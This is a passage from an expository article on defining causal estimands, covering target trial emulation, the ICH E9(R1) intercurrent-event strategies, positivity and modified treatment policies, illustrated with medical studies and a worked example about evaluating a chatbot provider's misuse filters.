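To see how much his results depended on the simulation, he repeated the study with a different mechanism, in which time moved in steps and the changing risk factor had only two levels. The phantom bias appeared again but was milder, and the gap for the marginal structural model changed sign. The problem with the matching intervals also came back. The rankings reversed less, with three different winners across the six targets instead of four. Leaving out a confounder did almost no damage (0.014 and 0.018) because this simulation had little confounding. There is therefore no reason to expect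 a gap of 0.33, or any other particular figure, in a different dataset.

His reanalysis of real data is less conclusive. The Stanford heart transplant study followed 103 patients, of whom 69 received a transplant and 75 died. The hazard ratio was 0.94 with the conditional Cox model, 0.67 with sequential stratification and 0.81 with risk-set matching. Every interval included 1, meaning no effect, and the interval for sequential stratification ran from 0.15 to 2.25. The methods may agree because transplants had little effect or because 103 patients are too few to tell.

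Karim then made a common mistake on purpose. He divided time into 180-day periods and counted patients as treated from the start of the period in which they had their transplant. This backdated 67 of the 69 transplants to the beginning of the study. The hazard ratios fell to 0.24, 0.15 and 0.18, a very large apparent benefit. Patients have to survive the wait to receive a heart, and the analysis credited that survival to the transplant, an error known as immortal-time bias. The definition of when treatment starts affected the results far more here than the choice between the three methods. A provider would make the same mistake by counting an account as "reviewed" from the start of the month in which a reviewer reached it.

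### When the wrong target gives the smaller error

Karim's results do support the method-first case on precision. When he ranked the methods by mean squared error instead of bias, the method for the effect of assignment came first for both versions of the effect among people who start, in 20 of the 31 settings for one version and 23 for the other, even though it targets neither. The variance of the matching methods was about 3.4 to 4.5 times as large as the variance of this method. The true values of these effects were also almost the same in this simulation.

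He gives a simple rule for such cases. If the on-target method has no bias, the off-target method has the smaller mean squared error when

Δ² < V_on − V_off

where Δ is the distance between the two targets and V_on and V_off are the variances of the two methods. An accounting along these lines correctly predicted which of sequential stratification and the assignment method would have the smaller error in 30 of the 31 settings.

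The chatbot example shows how much Δ matters. For always versus never filtering, the dashboard comparison is off by 0.14. With 2,000 accounts, its standard error is about 0.026, compared with 0.032 for the g-formula, so it is only slightly more precise despite its large bias. It would be more accurate than the g-formula only with a few dozen accounts, which is too few for either estimate to be useful.

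Now suppose the provider plans to filter every high-signal account in week 2 and no others, and wants to know what week-1 filtering would add. The true answer is −0.04. The plain coin-flip comparison estimates the effect under the staff's usual practice, which is −0.06, so it is off by only 0.02. It also uses all 2,000 accounts, while the on-target analysis can use outcomes from only the 1,600 whose week-2 treatment matched the planned rule. Below about 230 accounts, the coin-flip comparison has a slightly smaller mean squared error. With 100 accounts, its typical error is about 0.074, compared with 0.077 for the on-target analysis.

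So the precision argument is strongest for small studies whose two targets are close together. A provider with millions of accounts usually has less to gain, because more data reduces variance but not bias. If incidents are rare, though, even a large provider can have few events to analyse. The rule is also hard to use without first naming the estimand, since Δ is the distance to it. Karim knew Δ because he had simulated the data, but a provider would have to estimate it, often from the same noisy on-target analysis it hoped to avoid.

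## Starting from the question: target trials and the clinical-trial guideline on estimands

Karim's rule works only once someone has written down the target, and medical researchers have two well-developed ways to do this. Epidemiologists who work with existing records often write the protocol of a randomized trial that would answer their question. Drug companies and regulators follow an international guideline built around the events that can disrupt a patient's treatment. Both groups want to settle the question before choosing a method, but they disagree about how to write it down.

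### The protocol of a trial nobody has to run

A target trial is the randomized trial that would answer the question, written down as a protocol even if nobody can run it. Miguel Hernán and James Robins proposed the idea for observational studies, where analysts specify the trial and then imitate (or "emulate") it with the records they have. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, illustrate it with two diabetes drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide. Six parts of the protocol define the estimand:

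| Part of the protocol | In the example |
|---|---|
| Eligibility criteria | People with diabetes |
| Treatment strategies | Start semaglutide or start tirzepatide, with rules for changing the dose, stopping and switching |
| Assignment | Random, to one of the two strategies |
| Outcome | Cardiovascular disease |
| Start and end of follow-up | From assignment until five years later |
| Causal contrast | A comparison of the five-year risks, either for being assigned to each strategy or for following it |

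The treatment strategies take the most work to specify. The semaglutide strategy is a dynamic policy. It starts at a set dose, which doctors may adjust every three months for clinical reasons listed in the protocol. Patients stop or switch if they have serious adverse events or the drug does not work, both as defined in the protocol.

Suppose a man stops taking semaglutide because he dislikes his doctor, and a woman stops on the same day because she has had serious adverse events. Hernán and colleagues point out that he has deviated from the treatment strategy, while she has followed it. A pharmacy database would probably look the same for both. PICO, a scheme that names only the population, intervention, comparator and outcome, would not distinguish them either if the researcher wrote only "semaglutide therapy" as the intervention.

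The chatbot records from the earlier sections have the same ambiguity. Of the 1,000 accounts with strict filtering in week 1, staff left 640 low-signal accounts unfiltered in week 2. Those accounts deviated from "always filter", but they followed "filter in week 1, then only if the signal is high". In total, 320 of the 1,000 accounts followed "always filter" and 800 followed the signal rule. To measure how well staff complied, an analyst needs a written policy and the reason for each change. A log that only shows when a filter was switched off does not include the reason.

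### Being assigned to a policy and following it

The effect of assignment, which trialists usually call the intention-to-treat effect, compares the outcomes if everyone were assigned to one policy with the outcomes if everyone were assigned to the other, whether or not they followed it. The per-protocol effect compares the outcomes under the two policies had everyone followed their assigned policy.

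Suppose the coin flip in week 1 had assigned each account to "always filter" or "never filter", but the staff kept to their usual habits in week 2. The effect of assignment would be the −0.06 from the coin-flip comparison, and the per-protocol effect would be −0.20. Researchers often describe such an effect of assignment as "biased towards the null", since it shrinks as fewer people follow their assignment. Hernán and colleagues reply that the number correctly measures the effect of assignment and looks biased only to someone who wanted the per-protocol effect.

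The effect a provider needs depends on how it would carry out the policy. If the same staff will keep overriding the policy, the effect of assignment is a reasonable forecast. If software will enforce the policy from now on, the per-protocol effect is more relevant, and the effect of assignment could badly understate the filter's effect.

The effect of assignment is easier to estimate than a per-protocol effect, because randomization is enough if no outcomes are missing. To estimate a per-protocol effect, the analyst usually also has to measure and adjust for whatever influenced both adherence and the outcome, and cannot tell from the trial data whether the adjustment worked.

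Dropping everyone who deviated and comparing the rest is a common shortcut that misleads, because the people who adhere under one policy may differ from those who adhere under the other. In the chatbot example, it gives the dashboard comparison from the previous section, which was 14 points off. Hernán and colleagues describe a better approach, in which the analyst stops following people when they deviate and gives more weight to similar people who have not deviated. For semaglutide, the analyst would stop following the man who disliked his doctor but keep the woman with adverse events. An "as-treated" analysis would stop following both because both are off the drug, and so would lose patients who were adhering to the protocol.

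The contrast also has to specify how to handle competing events, which make the outcome impossible, such as death from cancer when the outcome is heart disease. Counting patients who die of cancer as free of heart disease gives a total effect, and supposing that nobody died of other causes gives a controlled direct effect. A third option, the separable direct effect, includes only the ways the drug acts on heart disease without affecting other deaths. Each effect corresponds to a different question, so an analyst who plans to "adjust for" deaths still has to choose which one to estimate.

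### A guideline built around disruptions

Regulators came to the same problem partly through confusion over missing data. Bretz's (2025) slides on the history of the guideline use the diabetes drug dapagliflozin as an example and describe the discussion between the company and the US regulator as "imprecise, but ultimately necessary". Some data that people had treated as missing were not missing, and the meaning of "intention to treat" had become unclear.

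In 2019 ICH, the international council that harmonises technical requirements for medicines, published its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, known as E9(R1). The addendum distinguishes stopping treatment from missing data. When a patient stops taking the drug but still comes to appointments, the measurements exist, and whether they are relevant depends on the question the trial is meant to answer. When a patient leaves the trial, the later measurements are missing, and the statistical analysis has to deal with that.

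ICH calls stopping the drug an intercurrent event. The term covers any event after the start of treatment that changes what the outcome measurement means or whether it exists, such as taking an additional drug, switching treatments or dying. An estimand under E9(R1) has four attributes: the treatments, the population, the variable (the outcome) and a summary such as a difference in means. The guideline offers five strategies for handling intercurrent events, and researchers may use different strategies for different events in the same study.

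Under the **treatment policy** strategy, the analyst uses the outcome whether or not the event occurred. Suppose a company switches on a new filter for a random half of its accounts, then rolls it back for some of them after complaints. The company counts all incidents in both halves, including those after a rollback. The answer is useful if the company would handle complaints the same way after a full launch. ICH notes that the strategy generally can't be used for death, because there is no later outcome to count.

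The treatment policy strategy contains no rule for later decisions, so it is not an intervention policy despite its name. It defines the effect regardless of what people did after the start, and Hernán and colleagues equate that effect with the effect of assignment.

Under the **hypothetical** strategy, the analyst asks what the outcome would have been if the event had not occurred. If a provider upgrades the underlying model halfway through a study of a filter, it may want to know how the filter would have performed if the old model had stayed in place. ICH asks researchers to specify the scenario, since "the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that none was available or that the patient did not need any. The provider would similarly have to specify a scenario in which it postponed the upgrade for everyone.

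The **composite variable** strategy makes the event part of the outcome. A provider could count an account as a failure if it had a misuse incident or if staff suspended it for misuse, so a suspension would no longer look like a success. The drawback is that a change in how readily staff suspend accounts would also change the outcome.

The **while-on-treatment** strategy counts only outcomes before the event. If users leave the service, the provider could compare incidents up to the day they left. ICH gives the example of a drug that relieves symptoms in terminally ill patients, where only the symptoms before death may be of interest. It asks for particular care when the event is more common under one treatment, and recommends reporting how soon the event occurred in each group.

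In the **principal stratum** strategy, the analyst restricts the population according to whether the event would occur under one or more of the treatments. For a filter that annoys people, this population could be the users who would keep using the service with or without the filter. This group differs from the users who actually stayed, because some who stayed without the filter would have left with it.

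The chatbot records show how much the choice matters. Take week-2 filtering as the intercurrent event and ask how much week-1 filtering reduced misuse:

| Strategy | Share counted, no week-1 filtering | Share counted, week-1 filtering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy: all incidents | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Hypothetical: incidents if staff filtered nobody in week 2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
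| Composite: an incident or week-2 filtering | 0.64 | 0.40 | −0.24 |
| While on treatment: only incidents without week-2 filtering | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Principal stratum: accounts that staff would leave unfiltered in week 2 either way | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The zero is misleading. Week-1 filtering does lower the risk, but staff then step in less often, so more accounts stay in the count. In the last row, the provider can't tell how many accounts belong to the group. Staff left 44% of accounts unfiltered without week-1 filtering and 68% with it, so the accounts they would leave unfiltered in both cases could make up anywhere from 12% to 44% of the total.

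### The dispute over E9(R1)

Hernán and colleagues argue that the target trial framework makes E9(R1) unnecessary. Hernán helped create the framework, so he is not neutral, but their objections are specific enough to check against the guideline.

Hernán and colleagues object first to the order of work. In their reading, researchers using E9(R1) list intercurrent events before they define the treatment strategies, although nobody can tell whether stopping a drug is a deviation until the strategy is clear. The guideline's layout supports this reading, since the sections on intercurrent events and the five strategies for handling them come before the one on treatments. But ICH also states that researchers need a clear understanding of the treatment when they construct an estimand, and that a well-specified treatment may already cover many events. If the treatment is drug A added to drug B, with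 B "dosed as required", then a change in the dose of B is not an intercurrent event. ICH reserves the five strategies for the events that remain. A careful user can therefore define the treatment strategies first, although the guideline doesn't make this order easy to see.

People who use E9(R1) have also emphasised the research question. *We must let the research question drive study methods* (Kahan, Morris and Cro, 2024) recommends using estimands to define a study's question precisely. *The estimands framework*, a primer by Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024), presents the guideline as a way to make treatment effects easier to interpret and to choose a suitable study design. *Choosing Estimands in Clinical Trials* (Ratitch, Bell and Mallinckrodt, 2020) discusses the treatment regimen and the assumptions behind each strategy, and works through clinical examples. All three came out before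 the 2026 critique, so none is a direct response to it. Hernán and colleagues cite *The estimands framework* among works that they think wrongly claim that a target trial needs E9(R1)'s strategies added to it.

The list of events does help people notice gaps in a protocol. Someone who thinks "semaglutide versus tirzepatide" is a finished protocol may realise it isn't when asked how to handle patients who add a third drug. A full target trial protocol would contain the answer, but only if its author thought of the problem.

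Hernán and colleagues also argue that "while on treatment" describes how to handle the data (an estimator) and doesn't specify the estimand. The chatbot table partly supports them. To get the zero, the provider keeps the accounts that staff filtered in week 2 and counts them as having no incident. If it dropped those accounts instead, there would be 80 incidents among 440 accounts without week-1 filtering and 80 among 680 with it, a difference of about −0.06. Both calculations use only incidents without week-2 filtering. The zero is a correct total effect, with week-2 filtering treated as a competing event. The −0.06 is a poor estimate of the effect if staff filtered nobody in week 2, which is −0.12, because it assumes that the accounts they left unfiltered were typical. An analyst can turn "while on treatment" into a proper estimand by stating how the outcome is defined after the event,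 which the name alone doesn't specify.

They object to principal strata because decision makers cannot act on them. A doctor can't prescribe a drug only to patients who would survive under either treatment, because nobody knows who they are. As a partial solution, ICH suggests that a trial studying patients who can tolerate a drug could give it to everyone for a short run-in period and then randomize those who tolerated it. That would work for some questions, and a provider could similarly try a filter on every account for a week. But once the run-in has identified the group, tolerating the filter is an ordinary eligibility criterion, which the target trial framework can handle without principal strata.

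Hernán and colleagues disagree more substantially with ICH about the hypothetical strategy. They accept hypotheticals in which people follow a realistic protocol, but not those that withhold rescue medication (an extra drug for patients who are doing badly) or make people continue despite serious adverse events. They think these scenarios would never happen in practice and that nobody can estimate their effects under reasonable assumptions. ICH also doubts the value of asking what would happen if patients who stopped because of an adverse reaction had continued, but it thinks it may be important to ask what would happen without rescue medication.

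Olarte Parra, Daniel and Bartlett (2021), in *Hypothetical estimands in clinical trials*, had already supplied much of what the guideline leaves out. They treat the intercurrent event as a second treatment that nobody randomized. If A0 is the assigned drug and A1 is rescue medication, the hypothetical effect is

E[Y(1, 0)] − E[Y(0, 0)]

which compares two static policies, each with rescue medication set to "none". The −0.12 in the table has this form. Their paper shows that some estimators from the missing-data literature give exactly the same numbers as estimators from causal inference. Analysts usually delete outcomes after a rescue, as in a diabetes trial that Olarte Parra and colleagues discuss, where insulin was the rescue drug. They show that the analysis can use these later outcomes too.

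Writing the effect this way also shows when it can't be estimated, because sequential exchangeability and positivity now have to hold for the rescue decision too. If doctors give insulin to everyone whose blood sugar passes a threshold, positivity fails. Whether Hernán and colleagues are right that nobody can estimate the effect therefore depends on how doctors decided when to give insulin. The chatbot's staff left a fifth of high-signal accounts unfiltered, so the −0.12 is identifiable. The scenario is also less far-fetched for software, because a provider can switch off a backup safeguard more easily than a doctor can refuse insulin, though switching it off may still be a bad idea.

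### From a plain question to an estimand

In *Translating Questions to Estimands in Randomized Clinical Trials with Intercurrent Events*, Stensrud and Dukes (2021) suggest resolving some of these arguments by asking what someone would do with the answer. (Stensrud also co-wrote the 2026 critique.) They follow the order of Pearl's slogan (define, identify, estimate) but want researchers to state the question in plain English first.

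They apply this to five clinical examples that other statisticians had used to argue for principal strata. In one, a trial found that siponimod delayed disability and made relapses less frequent in patients with multiple sclerosis. Researchers then asked whether the drug would delay disability in patients who would have no relapses with or without it. Stensrud and Dukes object that nobody can identify these patients, and that the researchers seem to have had two other questions in mind.

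One concerns future drugs. If siponimod delays disability partly through a route unrelated to relapses, a company might develop a drug that uses only that route. The matching estimand is a separable effect, the effect of a modified treatment that keeps one component of the original and drops another. For example, statins lower cholesterol but give some patients muscle symptoms, and PCSK9 inhibitors, a newer class of drugs, lower cholesterol without acting through statins' other routes. A company could similarly split a filter that both blocks a reply and warns the user, then build the two versions and compare them.

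The other question is who should get siponimod now. To answer it, Stensrud and Dukes recommend comparing effects across groups defined by characteristics doctors can measure before treatment, which may include a patient's predicted chance of relapse.

Another of their examples concerns canakinumab, a drug that reduces inflammation. Doctors may want to use an early blood test to decide whether a patient should continue with it. The estimand is then the effect of continuing rather than stopping, among patients who have started the drug and had a given test result:

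E[Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) | S(1) = s]

Here S(1) is the test result after starting the drug. For the chatbot, the corresponding quantity is the effect of filtering in week 2 among accounts that had filtering in week 1 and still have a high signal. This effect is −0.20, and staff can act on it because they see the signal before they decide.

Stensrud and Dukes argue that their alternatives need weaker assumptions than principal stratum effects, but they still need some. A separable effect requires a believable account of how the treatment could be modified, and answering the canakinumab question requires data on comparable patients who continued and who stopped.

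### When several emulated trials become one number

Even with a written protocol, the estimand can be unclear if people become eligible at several dates and the analyst starts a new trial at each date and pools the trials, as the sequential methods in Karim's benchmark do. *On estimands in target trial emulation* examines what the pooled estimate means if the effect differs between trials.

The chatbot records can serve as two such trials. The first starts in week 1 with all 2,000 accounts, and filtering lowers the incident share by 0.06 when the staff's usual practice follows. The second starts in week 2 with the 1,000 accounts that have not had filtering yet, and filtering lowers it by 0.14. The paper defines three ways to combine them:

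- Giving each trial equal weight answers what filtering does in an average trial. The result is −0.10.
- Weighting each trial by the number of eligible accounts answers what it does for an average eligible account-week. The result is −0.087.
- Standardizing each trial to the accounts present at the start answers what it does on average over time for the original population. The coin flip made the accounts in the second trial representative of that population, so the result is again −0.10.

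A standard pooled method, g-estimation with a single constant effect, gives −0.079 instead. It puts more weight on trials where treatment varies most among similar accounts, and the coin flip in week 1 produced more variation than the staff's decisions in week 2. No provider would choose that weighting. The differences are small here, but they would grow if the two trials' effects were further apart.

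Odds ratios and hazard ratios make the problem worse because they are non-collapsible. In the paper's data on antibiotics in intensive care, the odds ratio was 1.68 at the first visit and 5.7 at the second, and the usual pooled analysis gave 2.53. The paper also cites a review in which 30 of 38 target trial emulations reported odds ratios, hazard ratios or similar measures. Most of these researchers presumably thought about their protocol but picked the effect measure out of habit.

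The paper's own analysis uses E9(R1)'s treatment policy strategy inside a target trial, so the two vocabularies can be used together despite the dispute.

### How well emulation works

The best-known test of emulation is RCT-DUPLICATE, which tried to reproduce randomized drug trials using US insurance claims. Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), report on 32 trials, 30 finished and two still running. The team chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders seemed measurable in the claims data. For each trial, the team translated the design into a database protocol, matched new users of the two drugs on more than 100 characteristics, and registered the protocol before analysing outcomes.

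| | All 32 trials | 16 close emulations | 16 loose emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and database results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small relative to the statistical uncertainty | 75% | 88% | 69% |

In the close emulations, the claims data could reproduce the main features of the trial, but the loose ones often answered a different question. In a trial of inhaled drugs for chronic lung disease, for example, patients had to stop their existing maintenance treatment when they joined, so the result mixed the effect of the new drug with that of stopping the old one. The database study could not reproduce this, and its estimated ratio of 1.13 suggested harm where the trial had found a benefit, with a ratio of 0.85.

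This fits the view that a mismatched question can do more damage than a lack of randomization. But the team divided the trials into close and loose after the fact. The groups are also small, and the 95% interval for the correlation among loose emulations runs from 0.00 to 0.83. Removing one or two outlying trials moved the overall correlation to as low as 0.44 or as high as 0.86. Confounding probably explains some of the gap too. In three of the loose emulations, the team had replaced a placebo with a much cheaper class of drugs and expected differences in patients' wealth to distort the comparison. The two trials that were still running did, however, agree with the database predictions on all three yes-or-no measures once their results came out.

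We learn less from the project about repeated decisions. Eleven of the trials used a loading dose or adjusted doses during follow-up, and few patients in the claims data had followed those schedules. The team therefore compared people who started each drug and assumed that their doctors adjusted the dose sensibly. These emulations left out the schedule for changing treatment over time, and an evaluation of a changing set of safeguards would need that part of the protocol.

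### What study reports leave out

Researchers often don't state the question clearly even in ordinary randomized trials. Clark, Kahan and colleagues write in *Estimands* (2022) that recent work found research questions and treatment effects "often incompletely specified". In a systematic review of how clearly trial reports state their estimands, Cro (2022) discusses a case in which the investigators set outcomes to missing after patients stopped treatment or received rescue therapy, then fitted a statistical model. Readers had to work out from these technical choices which effect the trial estimated.

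Under the 2025 TARGET reporting guideline, researchers who emulate a target trial with observational data are expected to describe the trial's protocol and explain how they matched it to their data. This should make loose emulations easier to spot. The guideline can't improve the data, and it doesn't cover randomized trials such as the one Cro discusses.

### Revising the question

Question-first researchers change their questions when the data are inadequate, which is an obvious objection to their approach. Hernán and colleagues call constructing an estimand "an iterative process of adapting the initial causal question to the available data". Their example is a team that wants a separable effect but settles for a total effect for lack of data. ICH also expects several rounds, and wants agreement that a reliable estimate is possible before anyone finalises the estimand. The RCT-DUPLICATE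 researchers at Harvard Medical / Brigham Division of Pharmacoepidemiology (2023) draw the process as a series of hypothetical trials, each paired with a database study, which they revise until the data and design suit the question.

So the data do influence the choice of estimand, and the slogan "question first" is somewhat misleading. ICH allows researchers to abandon an estimand they cannot estimate reliably, but expects them to start from the trial's objective rather than let the method or the data collection determine the estimand. It may be hard for an outsider to tell why a provider dropped a question, because the provider could cite a lack of data when it really disliked the answer.

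The RCT-DUPLICATE team guarded against this by counting patients and checking whether the matched groups were similar, then registering the protocol, and only then looking at outcomes by treatment. A chatbot provider could likewise count how many accounts had followed each policy before anyone looked at incidents. When researchers use the treatment policy strategy because they cannot reliably estimate a more relevant effect, ICH recommends that they also present an estimate of that effect and explain its limitations. If the provider wanted to compare always filtering with never filtering but reported the effect of assignment instead, its headline figure would fall from 20 points to 6. Readers who didn't know about the switch could conclude that the filter was weak, when in fact the staff had mostly not followed the assignment.

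## Starting from what the data can support

Some researchers let the limits of the data shape their question from the start, whereas question-first researchers revise theirs only when the data turn out to be inadequate. If a counterfactual never occurs in the records, or nobody could bring it about, they replace it with one they can learn about. Díaz, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Effects Based on Longitudinal Modified Treatment Policies*, argue for this using the example of exercise. A standard analysis might estimate how much heart disease there would be if everyone exercised for exactly 30 minutes a day, but they find it hard to imagine an intervention that would achieve this, even in principle. A more realistic policy raises people who do less than 30 minutes to 30 and leaves everyone else's exercise unchanged.

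### When staff filter every risky account

Suppose we change one thing in the chatbot example. In week 2, staff now filter every account with a high signal, where before they filtered 80%. They still filter 20% of the low-signal accounts. The records for the 1,000 accounts without week-1 filtering become:

| Signal | Week 2 | Accounts | Accounts with an incident in week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Unfiltered | 0 | Unknown |
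| High | Filtered | 600 | 120 |
| Low | Unfiltered | 320 | 32 |
| Low | Filtered | 80 | 4 |

The value of "never filter" is 0.6 times the risk of an unfiltered high-signal account, plus 0.4 times 0.10. No such high-signal account exists any more, so its risk could be anything from 0 to 1, which puts the policy's value between 0.04 and 0.64. "Always filter" still has a value of 0.08. From these records alone, the provider can't tell whether always filtering is better than never filtering.

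Other policies are unaffected. "Filter only when the signal is high", with no filtering in week 1, still has a value of 0.16 because it never uses the missing action.

The missing row is a violation of positivity. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. A violation is structural if some units could never receive the action that the policy calls for, and practical if they could but few or none did in a limited dataset. The violation here is structural, so the bounds would still be 0.04 and 0.64 with two million accounts. Under the staff's old habits, a sample with only 12 high-signal accounts would have had about a 7% chance of containing no unfiltered ones. That violation would have been practical, and more data would have fixed it.

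Providers have good reasons to create structural violations. The riskier an account looks, the less willing staff are to leave it alone, so data on what happens without intervention are often missing for the accounts where a safeguard matters most.

### Shifting what staff would have done

A modified treatment policy starts from the action someone would have taken anyway, which statisticians call the natural value of treatment. For week 2, this is the action staff would have chosen if the provider had followed the policy in week 1 and dropped it just before the week-2 decision. It can differ from the recorded action because following the policy in week 1 may have changed the account's behaviour.

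Suppose that each week, software also filters a random half of the accounts that staff would have left unfiltered. Take an account that went unfiltered in week 1, developed a high signal and was filtered in week 2. Under this policy, the software might have filtered it in week 1. Its signal might then have been low, and staff would probably have left it unfiltered in week 2. In that case, its natural value in week 2 would be "unfiltered" rather than the recorded "filtered", and the software would have a 50% chance of filtering it.

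Díaz and colleagues extend the backward version of g-computation to such policies, and Hoffman and colleagues set out the steps for two decision times. For the altered chatbot records:

1. Predict the risk from each account's history and its actual week-2 action. This gives 0.20 for a filtered high-signal account, 0.05 for a filtered low-signal one and 0.10 for an unfiltered low-signal one.
2. Replace the actual week-2 action with the modified one. Filtered accounts keep their predictions. Half of the unfiltered low-signal accounts would now have filtering, so their average prediction falls to 0.075.
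3. Average these predictions for each week-1 action. A low-signal account now has an average risk of 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.07. The overall risk is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.07 = 0.148 without week-1 filtering and 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.096 with it.
4. Replace the actual week-1 action with the modified one. Filtered accounts stay at 0.096. The unfiltered ones are now half filtered and half not, which gives 0.122.
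5. Average over everyone, which gives 0.109.

If staff followed their new habits and there were no extra filtering, the risk across all 2,000 accounts would be 0.134. The policy would therefore lower it by 2.5 percentage points.

Positivity is easier to satisfy here than for "never filter". It only requires that, for every action and history in the records, the modified action has some chance of occurring with the same history. This condition holds because staff filter some accounts of every kind.

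This approach requires a stronger version of sequential exchangeability, in which the records must also include whatever influences both the current action and later actions. The calculation uses accounts that staff filtered in week 1 to predict how staff would treat newly filtered accounts in week 2. Suppose there had been no coin flip and a strict reviewer had handled the same accounts in both weeks, but nobody recorded who the reviewer was. The prediction could then be wrong even if the reviewer had no other connection to misuse. Díaz and colleagues show that the usual assumption is enough for a slightly different policy, which draws each action at random from the shifted distribution and ignores what staff would have done with that particular account.

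### Lowering a filter's cut-off

A filter's threshold is a natural case for a modified policy. Suppose the filter gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks messages above a cut-off, which staff set for each account each week, usually between 0.70 and 0.90. "Set the cut-off to 0.75 for everyone" may have no support among long-trusted accounts, because staff never treat them so strictly. The provider could instead evaluate a policy that lowers each cut-off by 0.05 where similar accounts have had cut-offs that low:

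new cut-off = a − 0.05 if a − 0.05 ≥ m(h), and a otherwise

Here a is the cut-off that staff would have chosen, and m(h) is the lowest cut-off in use for accounts with history h. If the lowest cut-off for trusted accounts is 0.80, a trusted account at 0.88 moves to 0.83, while one at 0.82 stays at 0.82. In a surgical example from Hoffman and colleagues, the policy shortens lung operations by 15 minutes only if they last more than an hour. Shortening every operation would require some to be faster than any on record.

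Accounts whose cut-offs did not change reduce the average effect. A provider should report the number of these accounts, because a small average effect could mean either that strictness does little or that few cut-offs changed.

Capping the cut-offs is harder to evaluate than shifting them. If the provider lowers every cut-off above 0.80 to exactly 0.80, many accounts end up at a single value that few may have had before. Díaz and colleagues explain that when the treatment is continuous, an estimate of this kind gains precision more slowly than an ordinary average as the sample grows. Shifts avoid this problem, and smaller shifts tend to give more precise estimates because the analyst doesn't have to weight a few unusual accounts very heavily.

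None of this helps a provider that uses one cut-off for every account. If that cut-off has always been 0.80, the data include no accounts at 0.75, and a shift of 0.05 has no more support than a shift of 0.50.

### Multiplying the odds

When an intervention is either on or off, there is no amount to shift, but the policy can change how likely it is. The statistician Edward Kennedy proposed a policy of this kind in 2019. It multiplies the odds of intervention by a chosen number δ. If an account with a given history has a probability p of being filtered, its odds are p/(1 − p). After multiplying by δ, the new probability is

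q = δp/(δp + 1 − p)

With δ = 2, a low-signal account's chance of filtering rises from 0.20 to 0.33. A high-signal account in the altered example has p = 1, so q is also 1 for every δ. If p were 0, q would stay at 0. The policy therefore never assigns an action that is impossible for an account.

For accounts without week-1 filtering, the altered example gives:

| δ | Chance of week-2 filtering with a low signal | Share with an incident |
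|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.158 |
| 1 (current practice) | 0.20 | 0.156 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.153 |
| Very large | Close to 1 | 0.140 |

Doubling the odds of filtering lowers the risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point, from 0.156 to 0.153. To estimate this by weighting, the analyst counts each filtered low-signal account 1.67 times, each unfiltered one 0.83 times and each high-signal account once. These weights are small enough that a few accounts don't dominate the result.

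The policy value never goes above 0.16, however small δ is, because high-signal accounts keep their filter. We can therefore estimate this value despite the gap in the data, but we can't use it to learn what would happen if those accounts lost their filter.

### Concentrations that some children never reach

Redefining the question for everyone is drastic when the data are thin in only a few places. In *Causal Inference for Continuous Multiple Time Point Interventions*, Schomaker, McIlleron and colleagues (2023) try to keep the original question wherever the data can support it. They study the HIV drug efavirenz, using data on 125 of the 478 children in CHAPAS-3, a randomized trial in Zambia and Uganda. The trial randomized a different drug in the children's regimen, so they have to analyse efavirenz like an observational exposure.

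Children on the same dose of a drug can have very different concentrations of it in their blood, partly because of a gene that affects how fast they break it down. If the concentration is too low, the drug may fail to control the virus. Schomaker and colleagues want to know what share of children would have a viral load above 100 copies per millilitre at 84 weeks if their concentration were the same at every visit, for each level from 0 to 6 mg/L. These shares form a dose-response curve. They can't estimate the curve by simply adjusting for weight and adherence (how reliably a child takes the drug), because earlier concentrations affect both.

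Doctors prescribe doses and can't hold everyone's blood at exactly 2 mg/L, so nobody could bring this counterfactual about. It is still useful, because doctors need a concentration to aim for. This counts against a strict rule that researchers should study only feasible interventions.

Some drug levels don't occur in some children. A child who breaks the drug down extremely slowly and takes every dose will never get down to 0.5 mg/L, and having plenty of other children at that level doesn't solve the problem. The altered chatbot records have the same problem. Staff left 320 accounts unfiltered in both weeks, but none of them had a high signal.

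For a single time point, Schomaker and colleagues give each combination of a level a and characteristics l a weight:

- 1 if the density of level a among people with characteristics l is above a cut-off c
- otherwise, that density divided by the density of level a in the whole population

The density measures how common a level is when it can take any value in a range. They apply the same idea to each person's history when there are several time points. If every combination has good support, the result is the dose-response curve. If none does, it is the average outcome among people who actually had level a, which is not a causal effect unless those people are comparable to everyone else. Most analyses fall between these two cases. The choice of c is partly arbitrary. They mention 0.01 as one possibility and suggest presenting results for several values.

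In their simulations, ordinary g-computation works well in some situations but is biased in others, where the weighted method recovers the weighted estimand. The weighted method can therefore be used to answer the replacement question, but the original curve remains unknown where data are missing.

The replacement can also be hard to interpret. In the altered chatbot example, unfiltered high-signal accounts have a weight of zero, so the formula gives 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 for "never filter". This is the earlier lower bound, which assumes that no high-signal account would have had an incident. Dividing by the total weight of 0.4 gives 0.10, the risk for low-signal accounts only. A provider that published either number as the risk for all accounts without filtering would badly mislead its readers.

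### Replies that a chatbot could have given

AI systems that generate or recommend content often choose at random among several options, and this randomness can supply counterfactuals that occur in practice. Two 2026 papers use it to define estimands.

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) recommends also logging, for each user, an item that the algorithm could have shown but didn't, and how likely that item was relative to the one it showed.

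Suppose a chatbot generates two candidate replies for each of 2,000 users and sends one at random. Some replies include a warning about misuse, and the chatbot includes one more often for users who seem determined to cause trouble.

| Users | Both replies warn | One reply warns | Neither warns | Risk of misuse if warned | Risk if not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 determined | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
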